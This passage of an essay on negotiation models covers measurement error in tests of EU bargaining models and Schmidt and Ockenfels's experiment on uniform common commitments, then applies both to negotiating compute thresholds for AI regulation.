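In his simulations, the agenda-setter model produced every outcome. With errors of 2 points in the recorded positions, his analysis always favoured that model over Nash's. It did so in 77% of simulations with errors of 4 points, and in fewer than 2% with errors of 8 points. An expert recalling a negotiation could easily misjudge a government's position by 8 points.

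In *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied that these results depend on an unrealistic assumption about how far apart the parties' ideal points are. They simulated positions closer to those in the real data and found that a correct procedural model would have won even with large errors. They still advised against discarding procedural models. Thomson was defending his own project, but the objection is serious because the result depends so much on the assumed positions.

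The procedural models may also have done poorly because researchers misjudged how bad a failure to agree would have been. A model that understates the harm of the fallback will predict too small a change. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (Franchino and Mariotto, 2022) covers negotiations between 1997 and 2013 in which failure would have been very damaging. The compromise model again did well. So did a procedural model that took this damage into account, though it was more sensitive to errors in the data. This is a reason to study the fallback in negotiations over AI thresholds as carefully as the parties' preferred numbers.

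### Expert memory and lucky positions

Some errors in the data may be systematic. An expert who knows that the outcome was 50 may remember the parties as more evenly balanced around 50 than they were, which would favour any model that predicts an average. Parties also change their positions as they negotiate, so the position an expert reports depends on which moment the expert has in mind. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, noted that researchers had tested models of shifting positions only on the final outcomes they predicted, without checking whether the individual shifts happened.

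Experts disagreed even more about power. Fifteen of them rated each government's power from 0 to 100, and their ratings ranged from 45 to 100 for France and from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg.

A state can also get a favourable outcome without having much power. Suppose five states with equal power want 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and the outcome is their average, 50. The middle state gets what it wants, but only because the others balance each other. If it wanted 100 instead, the average would rise by only 10 points, so its influence is a fifth of the change in its position. A researcher who saw only the original negotiation could not tell whether this state had dictated the result. The small states' good record may therefore be partly due to the positions they took. However, Golub found no sign that states with extreme positions had less estimated power.

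AI thresholds are harder to predict because some parties reject any number. Suppose three equally weighted parties negotiate over an exponent. One wants 24, one wants 26, and the third wants no threshold. If an analyst records "no threshold" as 27, just above the largest planned models, the average is 25.7. If the analyst records it as 30, the average is 26.7. Neither figure is wrong, but the choice changes the predicted threshold by a factor of ten.

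### Bargaining over one common commitment

The way a negotiation is set up can change what the parties are willing to accept, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change in 2014. A country that negotiates only over its own emissions pays the full cost of a cut but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it offers little. If countries instead negotiate over a single minimum carbon price, a higher price costs each country more but also makes every other country cut its emissions, so each has a reason to weigh what it gains from the others' cuts against its own cost.

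In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this idea with 500 participants in a Munich laboratory. Players in groups of four could invest in a shared project, and every unit invested brought a return to all four. The instructions did not mention climate change. In the main version, the players had different amounts of money and different returns. The table shows these figures and what each player gains or loses by investing 75 units alone or together with the other three.

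| Player | Starting money | Return per unit anyone invests | Invests 75 alone | All four invest 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | −45 | +45 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | −45 | +45 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | −15 | +165 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | −30 | +105 |

Players first decided whether to join the negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals, and afterwards everyone decided how much to invest. Each participant played five rounds, in newly mixed groups, under one of three systems:

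- **Individual commitments.** Each player promised an amount for itself, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement.
- **A separate figure for each player.** All negotiators had to agree on the full list of contributions, much as governments tried to do for the Kyoto Protocol.
- **One common minimum.** Each negotiator proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound all who had joined.

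The common minimum works like Moulin's rule with every phantom voter at the bottom of the range, so players have no reason to understate the minimum they want. The table shows average investment as a percentage of the best level for the group.

| What players negotiated | Binding agreements | Non-binding agreements | Binding, identical players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% | 41% |
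| A separate figure for each player | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| One common minimum | 83% | 52% | 57% |

When agreements were binding and players differed, the common minimum led to almost twice as much investment as individual commitments. Players were about equally likely to join under both systems. Only 43% of negotiations over separate figures ended in agreement, but those that did produced high commitments. Binding agreements raised investment by 31 percentage points under the common minimum, compared with 11 under individual commitments and 14 under separate figures.

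Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute most of the advantage of a common minimum to its being an obvious focal point when the parties differ. They point out that the advantage disappeared when all four players were identical, since equal contributions were then obvious under either system. This result only partly fits their explanation. With identical players, investment rose by 10 points under separate figures and fell by 26 under the common minimum. Most of the gap therefore closed because the common minimum did worse, which easier negotiation over separate figures cannot explain.

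### From a carbon price to a compute threshold

Part of Weitzman's argument applies to AI. A developer that delays a release to test its model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so it has a reason to promise little when it is negotiating only its own commitment. It may accept more if the same duty binds its rivals. At the 2024 Seoul summit, each company set its own thresholds. These resemble the individual commitments that did poorly in laboratory experiments.

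But the players in the experiment wanted nearly the same number. When all four took part, a common minimum of 75 was best for C, D and the group as a whole, and A and B wanted only slightly more, so the lowest proposal was a good one. Parties negotiating a compute threshold may want numbers that differ by factors of ten or more. Since a higher threshold means less regulation, the equivalent rule would adopt the highest threshold anyone proposed. In the earlier example with five parties, that would be the developer's 10^28, which would cover hardly any models.

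Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that in climate talks, some of the 192 countries will always oppose ambitious action. They suggest starting with a smaller club of major economies and using border taxes and financial support to bring in the rest. Aguirre's plan for an AI agency likewise starts with the countries that have advanced chip factories. A national legislature needs such a club less, because it can bind developers that would never volunteer.

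A single compute threshold also differs from the experiment's common minimum, which required everyone who joined to invest at least the same amount. A threshold may require a great deal of one developer and nothing extra of another, depending on which side of it their models fall.

Suppose two developers together have four models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Testing a model costs its developer 10 units, and each test is worth 6 units to each developer because it reduces the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry. If each developer has two of the models, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 costs each of them 20 and gains each of them 24, so both should support the change. If one developer has all four, it pays 40 to gain 24, while the other gains 24 for nothing. The first developer should then oppose the change, even though the total costs and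 benefits are the same. Anthropic, by McCandlish's account of its models, is closer to the developer with all four, yet it supports the lower threshold. Either it values the tests more than this developer does, or it has other reasons, such as its reputation.

A carbon price avoids the sudden jump, because a country's payments rise gradually with its emissions. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a uniform proportional rule may suit some problems better than equal contributions. For example, countries could pay into a climate fund in proportion to national income. A similar AI rule could require every developer above a low threshold to spend a fixed percentage of its training budget on outside testing. Legislators would still have to agree on the percentage, but a small change in a model's compute would no longer decide whether its developer faced the full burden or none.
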